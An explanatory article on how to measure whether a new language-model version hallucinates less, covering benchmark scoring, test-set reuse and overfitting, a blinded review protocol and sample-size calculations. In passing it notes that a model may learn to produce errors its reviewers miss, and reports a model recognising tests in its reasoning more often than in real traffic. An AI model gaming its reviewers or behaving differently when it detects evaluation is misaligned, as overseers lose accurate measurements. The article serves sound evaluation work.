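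The rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, counting only the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Aigazine reports that GPT-5.4 answered about 50% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 89%. So out of every 100 questions, it got roughly 50 right and 44 or 45 wrong, and declined or partly answered the other five or six. The table compares these results with those of two made-up models.

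| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (approximate) | 50 | 44.5 | 5.5 | 89% |
| More knowledgeable successor | 60 | 37 | 3 | 92.5% |
| More cautious model | 40 | 12 | 48 | 20% |

The successor gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but its hallucination rate is higher because it rarely declines to answer. GPT-5.5 could score badly for the same reason while making fewer errors on flagged conversations. The questions also differ, and a model that has learned more about the subjects people usually ask about may still know little about obscure ones.

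Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Per 100 questions, the three models would score about 5.5, 23 and 28. Under this equal-penalty rule, the index rises when either knowledge or restraint improves, so a feedback loop that mainly teaches facts could raise it a good deal without lowering the hallucination rate.

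HalluHard, a benchmark from 2026, is closer to the legal assistant's problem. Its conversations cover law, medicine, research and programming, and they run over several turns, so an early mistake can affect later answers. Models have to cite sources, and a grader with web search checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. Misreporting a real court decision therefore counts as an error.

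### Using one test set many times

A test set becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose the developer writes 20 prompts that all have a true hallucination rate of 5%, and tests each on 1,000 answers. The best prompt will score about 3.7% on average by chance, and will seem to have removed a quarter of the errors. On a fresh sample, its expected rate is 5% again. The effect is smaller if all the prompts are tested on the same questions, because their results will then be more alike.

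Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described how a contestant in a machine-learning competition could exploit this by submitting random answers many times, keeping the submissions that score above half, and combining them by majority vote. On a test with 1,000 yes-or-no items, 500 random submissions would produce a combined entry that scores about 65% on average. Blum and Hardt's remedy is to announce a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old score again, so the contestant can't learn from small random differences.

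Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a related safeguard in *The reusable holdout*. The analyst works freely on one set of data while a program keeps another in reserve. When the analyst asks for a result, the program computes it on both sets. If the two results roughly agree, it returns the one from the working set, which reveals very little about the reserve. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the reserve result with random noise added. In a hallucination audit, the working set could be the flagged cases that developers read, and the reserve could be similar cases they never see.

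In practice, reusing test data has often done little damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could test their entries on a public leaderboard throughout each competition, and a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

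That is reassuring for developers who see only a total score. But developers who work from an audit learn much more, because they read the individual cases and write rules or corrections for them. In Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay experiment, the optimiser's prompt did far better on the test questions when the optimiser had received those questions as feedback.

OpenAI suspected that some of the software flaws in a cybersecurity test had come up during its models' training, so it built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. It reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on the original and 5.5% on the new version. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the two scores may not be fully comparable. But developers could test for hallucination in a similar way, using questions that people asked after training ended.

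### A sounder test

A developer who wants to know whether a new version hallucinates less could do the following:

1. Write down in advance what counts as a hallucination, what evidence reviewers should use and which comparison will decide the result.
2. Draw a random sample of requests that users made after the last training run and the last prompt edit. Report flagged cases separately.
3. Have the old and new versions answer every request with the same tools and the same reasoning time.
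4. Remove the version names, shuffle the answers and give them to reviewers who had no part in the feedback loop.
5. Count the claims in each answer and the false ones among them. Record abstentions, and check for omissions against a list of necessary facts that an expert wrote without seeing the answer.
6. Have a second reviewer independently check a random share of each version's answers.
7. Publish the counts and margins of error. Afterwards, use the sample only as a regression set.

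The new version has to generate new answers because, as Lamparth and colleagues proved, scores on a fixed set of stored answers can't show what training will do. The reviewers should come from outside the loop because the model may have learned to produce errors the original reviewers miss. Outsiders might still recognise a version by its style, so it is worth asking them at the end to guess which version wrote each answer.

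When two reviewers check the same answers, the developer can use the overlap between their lists of errors to estimate how many errors both missed. The developer needs this estimate for each version because reviewers may catch a smaller share of the new version's errors. Suppose both versions hallucinate in 5% of answers, but reviewers catch 60% of the old version's errors and only 48% of the new version's. The measured rate then falls from 3% to 2.4%, even though the true rate is still 5%.

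The share of answers containing an error also depends on how many claims each answer makes. If an answer contains ten claims and each has a 0.51% chance of being false, about 5% of answers will contain an error. Cutting answers to eight claims lowers that to about 4%, even if each claim is no more likely to be true. The developer would see this only by reporting the number of claims and omissions alongside the hallucination rate.

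Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When OpenAI replayed real internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A developer can avoid replays by randomly assigning live users to the old or new version and sampling the answers they receive. This comparison is less precise because the two versions answer different questions.

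### How many answers it takes

Small improvements take a surprisingly large number of answers to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' hallucination rates, the number of answers needed from each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. Using 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a fall from 5% to 4%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0384 = 0.0859, and dividing by 0.01² gives 859. Multiplying by 7.85 gives about 6,700 answers per version.

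| Old rate | New rate | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |

The less often a model hallucinates, the more answers it takes to detect the same relative improvement. Detecting a one-fifth drop in the hallucination rate takes about 3,200 answers per version when the starting rate is 10% and about 35,000 when it is 1%.

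Ji and colleagues reported that checking took 20 minutes per answer. At that rate, checking 6,700 answers from each version would take about 4,500 hours. A smaller test would be quicker but may be inconclusive. With 500 answers per version, a measured fall from 5% to 4% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the new version could easily be worse than the old one.

Testing both versions on the same requests can substantially reduce the number of requests needed, because those on which both err, or neither does, cancel out of the comparison. Suppose both versions err on the same 2.5% of requests, the old version alone errs on another 2.5%, and the new version alone errs on another 1.5%. The error rates are still 5% and 4%, but about 3,100 requests are enough to detect the difference.

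The test needs more answers when reviewers miss errors. If the true error rates are 5% and 4% and reviewers catch 60% of each version's errors, the measured rates are 3% and 2.4%. The test then needs about 11,500 answers per version if each version answers a separate set of requests.

Counting claims instead of answers helps less than it seems to, because false claims tend to occur in the same answers. If a thousand answers contain ten claims each and the correlation between claims in an answer is 0.1, the 10,000 claims are worth only about 5,300 independent ones.

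A developer can also have an automatic grader check every answer, then send people all the answers it rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. Suppose it accepts 12,000 answers and people find errors in 10 of 1,000 sampled. The best estimate is that 120 of the accepted answers contain errors, but the true number could plausibly be from about 60 to 220. This method saves most of the reviewing time, but it leaves the developer least certain about the errors that the grader misses.
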